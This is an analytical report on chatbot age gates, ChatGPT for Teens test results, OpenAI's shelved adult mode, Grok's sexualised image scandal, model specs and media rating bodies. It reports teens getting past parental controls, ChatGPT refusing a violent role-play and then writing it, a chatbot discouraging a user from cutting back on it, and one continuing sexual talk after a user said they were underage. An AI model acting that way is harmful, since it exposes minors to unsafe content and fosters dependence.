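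Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that none of the accounts moved to the teen version. In some replies ChatGPT correctly gave the user's age as 13, yet the account kept its adult settings and nobody asked for proof of age. A parent who saw such a reply might reasonably assume that the teen protections were on.

The test involved too few accounts to yield an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on an account's age and on patterns over time. The testers were also imitating teenagers and may have behaved differently from real ones. But the system should not need weeks of analysis when a user plainly states their age. The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when in doubt, unless the system was confident that these users were adults or had not yet reassessed them.

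OpenAI might have a reason not to act on every such statement, since an adult may write "I'm 13" while drafting dialogue for a novel or quoting a pupil. Acting on all of them would restrict some adults by mistake, but those adults could appeal, whereas a child the system misses has no reason to complain.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user said they told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage and it continued using sexual language. A single account can't show how common this is, but it illustrates why an age check at sign-up is not enough if the chatbot ignores what users later say about their age.

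### What teenagers get behind the gate

An age gate protects minors only if the version they get is safer. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It is a collection of settings, instructions and filters on top of the ordinary chatbot, rather than a separate app or model.

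OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that, with teenagers, ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers also get reminders to take breaks and a study mode that offers hints instead of finished homework. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, such as signs of self-harm or an eating disorder.

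Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, on accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17. On 7 October it published the results and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

The gate did best at blocking romantic and sexual role-play, the task most relevant to an adult mode. ChatGPT refused every such request, before and after the launch. It was less consistent about violence. In one test it declined to role-play a scene in which a woman threatens to shoot herself, then wrote the scene in the next sentence. OpenAI's rules for minors forbid first-person violent role-play even when it isn't graphic.

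The results on mental health were mixed. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists selected in advance 201 prompts that they judged to call for a crisis resource, such as a telephone hotline or a referral to a doctor. The testers ran these prompts on accounts with a stated age of 13.

| What ChatGPT's answers contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
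| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% on prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression. The reviewers still judged much of the advice clinically sound and in some respects better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a teenager with an eating disorder a minimum number of calories and repeatedly encouraged her to tell her mother.

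The comparison doesn't show that the teen settings caused these changes, because OpenAI may have changed the model between July and September. The testers also did not measure how closely different scorers agreed. A fall in hotline referrals isn't always harmful, because teenagers who see them constantly may stop reading them, as people do with other warnings. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about attention disorders where the experts thought none was necessary.

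Teenagers could easily get around parents' controls. They could leave study mode by deleting a short tag from a message, and escape the quiet hours by changing the time zone on their device. When study mode was off, ChatGPT completed the homework in all 80 tests, though it usually suggested study mode first. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who said the new version did not behave very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way to tell.

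The sharpest dispute is over alerts to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Longer tests ran for weeks and included hundreds of prompts about crises. In those tests, parents received four alerts, one of which arrived three days after the first serious disclosure.

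OpenAI objected that the alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the accounts linked for longer had produced no alerts either.

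OpenAI's objection weakens the finding, since an alert that was not yet active could not have failed, and Common Sense Media has not said how many accounts remain after excluding those with inactive alerts. But the objection doesn't explain the delays in the longer tests. The waiting period is also a weakness if parents don't know about it, and OpenAI mentioned it on a help page only after the tests. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, which would, if anything, give it a reason to be lenient.

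For explicit fiction, these results are fairly encouraging about how the chatbot behaves once it treats someone as a minor, but identifying minors is the weak point. For emotional dependence, the weak point is mostly the chatbot's behaviour, because it talks much like a friend even to a correctly identified teenager. When a tester told ChatGPT that friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied that they did not have to stop.

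### Character.AI shuts minors out

Character.AI, whose users talk to millions of invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them starting on 25 November 2025. The company had faced lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the service.

There is little evidence of what the ban achieved. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes the company's enforcement of age limits as weak and reports anecdotally that young people still got in. It bases this partly on TikTok posts in which young people shared funny conversations and characters they had made. These posts show that some minors used the service, but not how many or whether the number fell.

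A ban also removes uses that nobody objected to. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* cites a user who wrote that a companion app had helped with their mental health until an age restriction locked them out. Another wrote that many teenagers use such apps for comfort and creativity, not mainly for sexual content. A third recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. These people chose to write about the subject, so their comments are weak evidence about teenagers in general, but they describe a harm that a count of blocked accounts would miss. Suddenly losing a chatbot could itself harm a user who depends on it.

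Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that, according to the court filings, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. It was expensive to run and earned little. Neither account separates the effect of excluding minors from the company's other problems, so the bankruptcy doesn't show whether a companion service can survive without teenagers.

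### Where people go instead

A teenager who can't pass an age check may give up or go somewhere that doesn't check. The best evidence on this comes from pornography sites, because many American states and the United Kingdom have made them verify ages.

In a 2025 study, David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states that had passed age-verification laws with a statistical estimate of what they would have been without the laws. Searches for the largest site that obeyed the laws, by checking ages or withdrawing from the state, fell by 51%. Searches for a large rival that had not complied rose by 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%.

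Those percentages have different baselines, so adding them doesn't show whether people looked at less pornography overall. The data also don't distinguish minors from adults. Many who moved to the other site were probably adults who could have passed the check but did not want to show a document to a pornography site. If so, the laws sent some adults to less scrupulous sites without protecting any child. The study does show that the fall in visits to compliant sites can be much larger than the fall in exposure.

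The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to use "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025. Facial age estimation and document checks can qualify, but asking users to tick a box doesn't. Pornhub's owner later reported that visits from the UK had fallen by 77%. Some of the missing visits may have come from people in the UK using VPNs, which can make a visit appear to come from another country. According to Ofcom, the regulator, the number of people using VPNs each day more than doubled to over 1.4 million in August 2025, then fell to about 900,000 by November. The decline suggests that many people who started using VPNs soon stopped.

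The British rules fit chatbots awkwardly. In the Act as passed in 2023, the duties for services that publish their own pornography exclude text-only material, so a written story is a harder case than a generated picture. Australia's rules address chatbots more directly. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit conversations to check users' ages first, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that don't comply. Data on how Australian teenagers responded would be much more relevant to chatbots than data on pornography sites, especially if it covered services that ignored the codes.

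Writing for an American technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans are failed ideas from social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against specific harms. The displacement of users supports part of this argument, but "ineffective" is too strong a word for age verification, which deters some users and delays others. Parental controls also work only if parents set them up and children don't know how to get around them, for example by changing the time zone.

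Teenagers are probably more likely to leave the more the gate takes away. A teenager who loses only sexual role-play can still use ChatGPT for homework and conversation, and may not care enough to look for another chatbot. One who loses a companion altogether has a stronger reason to look, and may end up on a service with no age check, crisis referrals or parental alerts. This is a reason to restrict particular kinds of content before excluding minors entirely, at least where the restricted version is safe enough for them to use.

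## What happened when companies offered adult modes?

OpenAI promised adults erotica in ChatGPT, then shelved the plan five months later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released permissive settings for its chatbot Grok. Within weeks of Grok's new image editor reaching all users, people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent.

### OpenAI's promise and retreat

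In May 2024, OpenAI published its first Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and many users and developers responded that they wanted a "grown-up mode". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts while prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that "erotica for verified adults" would arrive in December. According to The Decoder, he had not warned his staff, and the company had introduced an advisory board on well-being only hours earlier.

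Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026) reports that in December an OpenAI executive moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. The advisory board unanimously opposed the project when it was updated on progress in January, although OpenAI had already told members it meant to go ahead. In early March the company dropped the first-quarter date too. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said that other improvements mattered to more users, but that OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults.

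On 26 March OpenAI said the plan was on hold indefinitely, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The company wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about a product. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian article from September, found that ChatGPT still restricted explicit content and that the adult mode had no launch date, though OpenAI had not ruled it out. OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan by December 2026.

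### Why OpenAI shelved it

Press reports give several reasons for the decision, some of which are stronger arguments against adult modes in general than others. The most specific reason was that age prediction let too many minors through, which a stricter age check could largely prevent.

The advisers' other main objection concerned adults, so even a perfect age gate would not resolve it. They argued that erotica from a chatbot could make people emotionally dependent on it. One adviser, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". Employees also feared that users would become compulsive, drift towards more extreme content, and neglect their real relationships.

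These were predictions, since nobody had used the mode. The three-week Replika trial, which found no overall effect on users' social lives, did not test erotica. The predictions are also more plausible for someone who spends every evening in sexual role-play with the same character, and may well become attached to it, than for someone who asks for one explicit story about two invented adults and has little to become attached to. OpenAI could have offered explicit stories without ongoing sexual role-play, but the press accounts don't mention whether it considered doing so.

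The commercial case was also weak. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, but some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The article suggests this objection may have been decisive. In the same week, OpenAI closed another consumer product, its video generator Sora. Some employees also doubted that the project served the company's mission, and *OpenAI shelves adult mode chatbot amid ethical concerns* mentions staff resignations.

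Kireyev and Vitorino's work on market shares suggested that competition would push companies to soften their refusals, but investors pushed OpenAI the other way. The investors' reasoning depended on OpenAI's size and its business customers, and a small company with little reputation to lose might reach the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's decision to shelve its adult mode is therefore poor evidence that such a mode would harm users, though it is better evidence that one is difficult to build.

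### Loosening one limit can loosen others

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them write it reliably. The Next Web reports that models trained on data that included sexual material also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out. The company also struggled to allow erotica while blocking scenes of child sexual abuse or sex without consent.

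Training a model to write about consensual sex between adults can also change its answers on other subjects, even though an opt-in mode looks like a switch for one kind of content. The training adjusts the same parameters that shape those other answers, and the model generalises from its examples in ways that developers cannot fully predict.

At least two things could have gone wrong. The training data may have contained some of the forbidden scenarios, which the model then learned. Or the model may have generalized too broadly from the data, for example by learning to fulfil sexual requests in general. It's unclear from the press accounts which happened. Cleaner data would help with the first problem. For the second, developers would need to train the model on closely matched permitted and forbidden requests so that it learns to tell them apart.

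A filter on the model's answers could catch some of the failures. But on a service of ChatGPT's size even a good filter would miss many. With invented figures, suppose users request 10 million explicit stories a week, one in 1,000 strays into a forbidden scenario, and the filter catches 95% of those:

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 500

Five hundred forbidden stories would still reach users every week. Fiction is also hard to filter, since a character's age or unwillingness may become clear only after many messages. A stricter filter would catch more of these cases but also interrupt more permitted stories, bringing back the over-refusal the mode was supposed to end.

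OpenAI planned to limit harm by starting with text and leaving out erotic images, voice and video. This would have kept ChatGPT from making explicit pictures of real people, though a user could still have asked for an explicit story about a named colleague.

### Grok's permissive settings

xAI marketed Grok from the beginning as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Its restrictions on sexual images depended partly on the user's settings. On 14 January 2026 Musk described the intended rule in a post reproduced by Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. If a user had enabled "NSFW" content (short for "not safe for work"), Grok was supposed to show nudity above the waist, but only of imaginary adults. Musk took his standard from R-rated films in the United States and said it would vary with local law.

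This opt-in is reasonable in principle, because an adult chooses to see a kind of picture that cinemas have shown for decades, and the person in it doesn't exist. But by the time Musk posted, Grok's users had been doing something else for weeks.

According to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images in December 2025. The tools were built into the social network X, so a user could take an ordinary photograph from a stranger's post, have Grok sexualise it, and publish the result on the same site. By January people were making realistic sexualised pictures of real people, mostly women, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children.

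Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and other countries opened or widened investigations. xAI first stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. X then announced changes meant to prevent Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges these assurances were misleading because people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

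The payment requirement addressed the wrong part of the problem. As Popular AI points out, a paywall changes who can ask for an edit, but the tool still needs rules about which edits to allow. Payment might deter casual users, and billing records could help trace offenders. But a subscriber can misuse a photograph as easily as anyone else, and Jones argues that the change merely made the abuse profitable. Neither account gives the number of images before and after the change, so the requirement may have reduced the abuse without ending it.

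It isn't clear how much of the abuse depended on the NSFW setting, because many of the pictures may have shown revealing clothes rather than nudity, and the editing tools were open to everybody. But the setting could not have made the pictures acceptable. When a man asks for a sexualised picture of a classmate, his choice to see such material doesn't justify making it, because she is the one harmed. Musk's rule accounted for this by excluding real people. To enforce it, Grok had to reliably tell real people from invented ones and refuse requests for sexualised pictures of real people.

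Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. Jones alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was under age. Assuming good intent is a sensible way to reduce needless refusals when someone asks how a poison works, since most people who ask are students or novelists, but it is a poor rule for requests to undress a stranger in a photograph, because the picture harms her whatever the user intended.

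The companies reply that they prohibit sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people without consent. They say that bad actors deliberately got around their safeguards, that they promptly tightened those safeguards, and that they work with the police. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July xAI sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user. No court has ruled on the two states' allegations, which rely heavily on press investigations.

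### Companion apps

Some companion apps have offered sexual role-play for years, so they should provide better evidence than ChatGPT or Grok. But no study seems to have compared people who turned on an adult setting with similar people who did not, or followed them for long enough to detect dependence.

The best-known case is Replika, which sold erotic role-play to paying subscribers until it abruptly removed the feature in February 2023. Many users complained that their partner had changed overnight, and the following month the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. The users' distress suggests that some had become deeply attached, but the complaints don't establish how common this was or whether erotica had caused the attachment.

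Character.AI phased in its ban on minors, starting with a limit of two hours of chat a day, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users*. A company that launches an adult mode as an experiment should plan to end it just as gradually, since some users will have come to depend on it.

### Defaults, settings and fixed limits

An adult mode would extend a system that AI companies already use. Users can change some default behaviour, but some limits stay in place whatever anyone asks. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority that determines who can override it.

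| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in a conversation, and no developer | Never write a recruitment pamphlet for a terrorist group |
| System | Only OpenAI | Don't write erotica on request |
| User | A user or developer who asks explicitly | Don't insult people, unless a user asks for a "roast" |
| Guideline | Anyone, even by implication | Don't swear, unless asked to talk like a realistic pirate |

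Another level, between "system" and "user", covers instructions from developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models. Developers can narrow or widen much of what a model does, but they cannot unlock erotica.

OpenAI's example is close to the explicit short story about two invented adults. A user asks for a "steamy" story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write a suggestive version without the explicit detail. OpenAI placed this rule at the system level, where it can vary rules by a user's age. It could therefore have offered an adult mode by changing the rule for verified adults and keeping it for everyone else, without having to remove a fixed limit.

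Root rules don't allow that, even with a warning. In OpenAI's example of the terrorist pamphlet, an unacceptable answer condemns the group and then writes the pamphlet. OpenAI explains beside it that the content is disallowed "even with a disclaimer". Sexual content involving minors is even more restricted. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the February 2025 edition, which let a model translate or edit erotica that a user supplied, but not sexual material about children.

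OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the red lines and the order of authority stayed essentially the same. A Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), describes an adjustable default that the model should answer objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks it to take a particular point of view. The model should not adopt one merely because it guesses that the user would like it.

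Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining reasons and the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. But the constitution also separates fixed limits from defaults that users can change. Claude must never generate sexual material involving children, whatever reason a user gives. By default, it may suggest professional help to someone who describes personal struggles. A user who only wants to talk can ask it to stop, as long as nothing suggests they are at risk.

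Models don't always follow their written rules. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These tests cover tone and personality as well as safety, so they don't show how often the models broke fixed limits. But they do mean that a model with an adult setting would sometimes refuse content the user had unlocked and sometimes write content that no user may unlock.

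### What an opt-in shows about consent

Turning on a setting is better evidence of what a user wants than reading past a warning, because the user may not have noticed the warning but must have chosen the setting deliberately. For an explicit story, that choice is most of what a company needs to know, since the harm from a story the user regrets is usually small and short-lived.

But a setting records only that somebody using the account once chose it. Households share accounts, so the person reading may not be the person who chose. The choice may also have been poorly informed. OpenAI wanted long-term research on emotional attachment because it did not know how explicit chats would affect people. If it had launched the mode in December 2025, its opt-in screen could have warned that dependence was possible, but not how likely it was or whom it tended to affect.

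Another problem is that a user's circumstances can change after she opts in. A woman might turn on romantic role-play in March, when she is curious and in good spirits. By October, she might have lost her job and be talking to the same character for four hours a night. The setting is still on, but she chose it when she was less vulnerable. If she becomes suicidal, her choice in March doesn't justify the chatbot staying in character.

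Asking her again each month would be better than never asking, but it would probably achieve little, because a user who has become dependent is especially likely to agree to continue. The company could instead let the chatbot judge when she is no longer choosing freely, but that risks treating adults as incapable of running their own lives. OpenAI's October 2026 Spec addresses this tension in general terms. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it allows the model to help users consider what they might later regret, but forbids it from treating its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a choice they have already made.

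That principle works well for the Spec's own example of an angry email, where a moment's reflection may be enough. It works less well for dependence, because regret may come months later and the conversations themselves may weaken the person's judgement. OpenAI's incentives also matter. *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. A romantic mode would test that commitment, because the most dependent users are likely to spend the most time with it.

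Making the permission conditional could respect both the user's earlier choice and their later state. Under Anthropic's rule about professional help, a user's request to stop suggesting it holds only while there is no sign of danger. An adult mode could likewise suspend sexual role-play during a crisis and respond to the crisis directly, whatever the settings, though the chatbot will sometimes fail to recognise a crisis.

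People could also set limits for themselves while they are well. A user who turns on a romantic companion might choose a daily time limit and require a day's wait before raising it. The company would then enforce the user's own decision, although anyone frustrated by the limit could switch to another app.

Some adults may want a more restricted chatbot. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), the journalist Mike Elgan complains that the teen version is barred from professing feelings for the user but the adult version isn't. He calls this an admission that the company knows its product is harmful. That goes too far, since a limit that suits a thirteen-year-old may be an over-refusal for an adult novelist. But his complaint does point to an inconsistency in how companies use consent. OpenAI would have required adults to opt in to erotica, yet adults can get a chatbot that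 talks like an affectionate friend without choosing one.

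## How well have industry rating bodies worked?

OpenAI and xAI decided for themselves what their adult settings would allow. The film, music and games industries have mostly regulated themselves too, but some of them created separate bodies to make or check the ratings. Those bodies have existed long enough for researchers to test how accurate the ratings are, whether standards stay consistent over time, whether shops enforce the ratings and whether parents use them.

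### Why industries rate themselves

Industries have usually started rating their products when politicians threatened to do it for them. Hollywood adopted film ratings in 1968, when its production code was collapsing and the Supreme Court had just confirmed that states could restrict what minors may buy. Record companies agreed in 1985 to mark explicit albums, under pressure from a parents' campaign that reached the US Senate. The video game industry's trade association founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, a year after senators held hearings on violent games and threatened to regulate them. In 1996, according to The Escapist's *Think of the Children*, Congress passed a law that required new televisions to contain a V-chip, which blocks programmes by their rating, and called for ratings that the chip could read.

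A rating system lets companies continue selling adult material while helping parents avoid it, and it keeps the government from setting the standard. But the companies whose products need ratings generally fund the system, and a milder rating usually means a larger audience. A studio that gets a PG-13 instead of an R, for instance, can sell tickets to 15-year-olds who come without an adult. How well the system works therefore depends a lot on who decides the ratings and what happens to a company that hides content from them.

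### Who decides, and what a breach costs

According to Kotaku's *How Game and Movie Ratings Work*, the American film board is a group of parents who watch a film, discuss it and vote. The ESRB can't work this way because a game may last 50 hours and change with the player's choices. ESRB's *Ratings Process* says that the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire and supplies a video that includes the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video but don't play the game. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the board keeps the raters' names secret and bars them from having any ties to the industry. An older article, bit-tech's *The Ratings Game*, put the publisher's fee at $2,000 to $3,000.

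American broadcasters rate their own programmes, and record companies choose which of their own albums get the "Parental Advisory" sticker. In 2001 the Netherlands introduced Kijkwijzer, which covers films, television and DVDs. Gosselt and colleagues explain that the government and the industry share responsibility for it, and that public broadcasters must use it. Pan European Game Information (PEGI), a similar system for games, followed two years later. In both systems, trained coders apply set criteria.

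| System | Who decides | Who pays | Who can challenge a rating | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US films | A panel of parents | Film companies, through fees | The film company | Loss of the rating |
| US television | The broadcaster | The broadcaster | Viewers can complain to a monitoring board | No fine |
| US music | The record company | The record company | Nobody, formally | No fine |
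| US games (ESRB) | At least three trained raters | Publishers, through fees | The publisher, who can also change the game and resubmit it | Up to $1 million for boxed games |
| Dutch films and television (Kijkwijzer) | Trained coders at the companies | Mainly the industry | Viewers can complain | A warning or a fine |
| European games (PEGI) | The publisher proposes and an administrator checks | Publishers, through fees | Publishers and consumers | Up to €500,000 |

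ESRB and PEGI differ in how much weight they give to context. In ESRB's *A Conversation with Bill and Rocco*, a staff member says the raters want to see why a character's head is being cut off, not just a montage of decapitations. PEGI applies its criteria whatever the context. When the publisher of *Ruined King* argued in 2021 that the story made an execution-style killing suitable for 12-year-olds, PEGI's complaints board kept the rating at 16. PEGI also rated a text adventure 18 because it taught the rules of a casino game. Set criteria make ratings more predictable and easier to check, but they can result in a few paragraphs about gambling getting the same rating as a simulated casino.

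PEGI's published list of disputes gives some idea of whether appeals make ratings more lenient. It contains 37 rating decisions between 2004 and 2022, in which the board upheld 17 ratings, lowered 15 and raised 5. Some of the reductions look sensible (a Scrabble game went from 16 to 12), and the board has not lowered a rating since 2014. Publishers win some appeals, but the list doesn't suggest that this has made PEGI's standards more lenient over time.

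Penalties look weaker in practice than on paper. Under PEGI's code of conduct, a publisher that deliberately conceals important content faces a fine of €100,000 to €250,000 for a first breach. A negligent omission costs €5,000 to €20,000, as does using an 18 rating to promote a game, a rule that suggests some publishers think the rating attracts players. In 2023 PEGI fined Activision Blizzard and Plaion €5,000 each for failing to disclose loot boxes, purchases that give the player a random reward and that critics compare to gambling. Both companies corrected their store listings at once, but €5,000 is a very small sum for a publisher the size of Activision Blizzard.

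### Do the ratings match the content?

Ratings have been least accurate where the seller makes the final decision. In a 1998 study for the Kaiser Family Foundation, Dale Kunkel and colleagues found that nearly eight in ten American television programmes with violence lacked the "V" label meant to mark it. Even if the guidelines did not require a "V" for mild violence, as broadcasters could argue, that would hardly explain so many omissions.

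The ESRB did better, though far from perfectly. In 2004 Kevin Haninger and Kimberly Thompson published a study of 81 games rated for teenagers, having played each for at least an hour. In 39 of them (48%) they found content that could have justified a descriptor the ESRB had not assigned. Some of these cases were disagreements about when content warrants a descriptor.

Because the ESRB relies on the publisher's footage, it can miss content the publisher leaves out. This weakness became public in 2005, when players unlocked a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The ESRB changed the game's rating to "Adults Only", and in 2006 it raised its maximum fine to $1 million. Publishers must now disclose even locked content if it could affect the rating. ESRB staff also play boxed games after release, usually for four or five hours. That is long enough to catch careless omissions, but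 they may miss a scene near the end of a 50-hour story.

Loot box labels are easier to check for accuracy than violence ratings, because a game either sells random rewards or it doesn't. The ESRB and PEGI both introduced a loot box label in 2020. In *Beneath the label*, Xiao (2023) checked whether the two bodies agreed. Of the games that either body had labelled, 60.6% lacked the other's label, but this fell to 16.1% in a comparison he considered fairer. The two bodies disagreed mostly because the ESRB refused to label older games. Xiao found only five cases in which a body had mistakenly omitted the label, and he concluded that buyers could generally trust the labels on new releases.

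Labelling was much worse for mobile games. Google's Play Store gets its ratings from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), whose software assigns a rating as soon as the developer fills in a questionnaire. Xiao found that 71% of popular games there that were known to contain loot boxes had no label for them. He calls these games non-compliant, but the IARC required the label only for games submitted after February 2022, so many developers may have broken no rule. Either way, a parent who sees no label can't tell whether the game has no loot boxes or is just old.

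Apple's App Store uses its own age ratings. In *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, Xiao and Lund (2025) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain before and after new industry rules took effect in July 2024. Among the games with loot boxes, 23.5% disclosed them, always somewhere hard to find, and 8.6% consistently gave the odds of each reward. None asked for a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to a minor. The researchers had sent evidence of the breaches to Apple and to Ukie, the trade body that wrote the rules, but every game that had broken the rules was still breaking them months later.

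The difference between boxed and mobile games is partly due to how many games there are. PEGI (2026) estimates that console stores carry tens of thousands of games, mobile stores hundreds of thousands, and platforms for user-made games several million. Testing 300,000 mobile games for five hours each would take 1.5 million hours, or more than 800 people working full-time for a year, and developers would have updated many of the games by then.

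### Do standards stay the same?

Film raters have grown more tolerant of some kinds of violence. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that gun violence in the most popular PG-13 films had more than doubled since the rating began in 1984 and now exceeds that in comparable R-rated films. Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota also found that violence and sex increased in PG and PG-13 films released from 1992 to 2003.

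The board may have applied the same test for gore throughout, while film-makers learned to pass it with more guns. Daniel Romer, who led the Annenberg research, says studios get a PG-13 by leaving out blood and suffering and by making the shooting seem justified. PG-13 films also rose from under a third of the 30 top-grossing films to more than half, so the category may now include films that studios would once have made for an R rating.

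To test whether parents agree with the board, the Annenberg team showed 610 parents short clips of gun violence from real films, some of them R-rated, with the blood edited out to imitate a PG-13. Most thought that films with justified violence were suitable from age 15 and those with unjustified violence from 16. Parents who often went to the cinema were more lenient and accepted even the unjustified violence at 13. Ninety seconds of shooting may also look worse than the same scene within a two-hour story. Still, the film board is made up of parents so that its ratings will reflect what parents think, and on gun violence it seems to be about two years too lenient.

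Games ratings in Europe have recently become stricter. In March 2026, PEGI announced what the law firm Reed Smith (2026) calls its most significant reform in over a decade. Besides violence and sex, PEGI now considers how a game makes money and keeps people playing. Games that sell loot boxes get at least a 16. Games that reward players for returning every day get at least a 7, and those that penalize players for staying away get at least a 12. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) reported that PEGI's British administrator began applying the loot-box rule to existing digital games in October.

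A rating standard that never changed would still not cover loot boxes, which barely existed when PEGI began, though a parent may find it odd that a familiar football game is suddenly rated unsuitable for a 12-year-old. Stability is mainly useful for stopping companies from gradually getting worse material into the same category, as studios appear to have done with PG-13.

### Do shops and cinemas enforce them?

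Enforcement has the most encouraging record of the four. From 2000, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to try to buy products with restrictive ratings or warning labels. The last survey appears to be the one from spring 2012, which the FTC published in 2013. The table shows how often the teenagers succeeded.

| What the teenagers tried to buy | 2000 | 2003 | 2010 | 2012 |
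|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game rated M (17 and over) | 85% | 69% | 13% | 13% |
| Ticket to an R-rated film | 46% | 36% | about 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVD | not tested | 81% | 38% | 30% |
| Music with a "Parental Advisory" sticker | 85% | 83% | 64% | 47% |

Games went from one of the easiest products for a teenager to buy to the hardest. Part of the improvement may come from the teenagers shopping at different stores. FTC figures show that in 2005 they bought M-rated games on 35% of visits to national sellers but 63% of visits to regional or local ones. The 2012 survey covered only national and regional chains. This can't explain the whole change, because the 35% rate at national sellers in 2005 was already far above the 13% rate in 2012.

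The best evidence that shops' own routines matter comes from Target. In 2012 it turned away all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game, but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried. Both ratings suggest the same minimum age, so the difference probably lay in how Target trained and checked its staff for each product. Games retailers had formed a council with the ESRB in 2006, and its members run their own undercover checks. By 2008, GameStop was turning away 94% of underage buyers (FTC, 2008). The music sticker has no minimum age, so cashiers have less to enforce.

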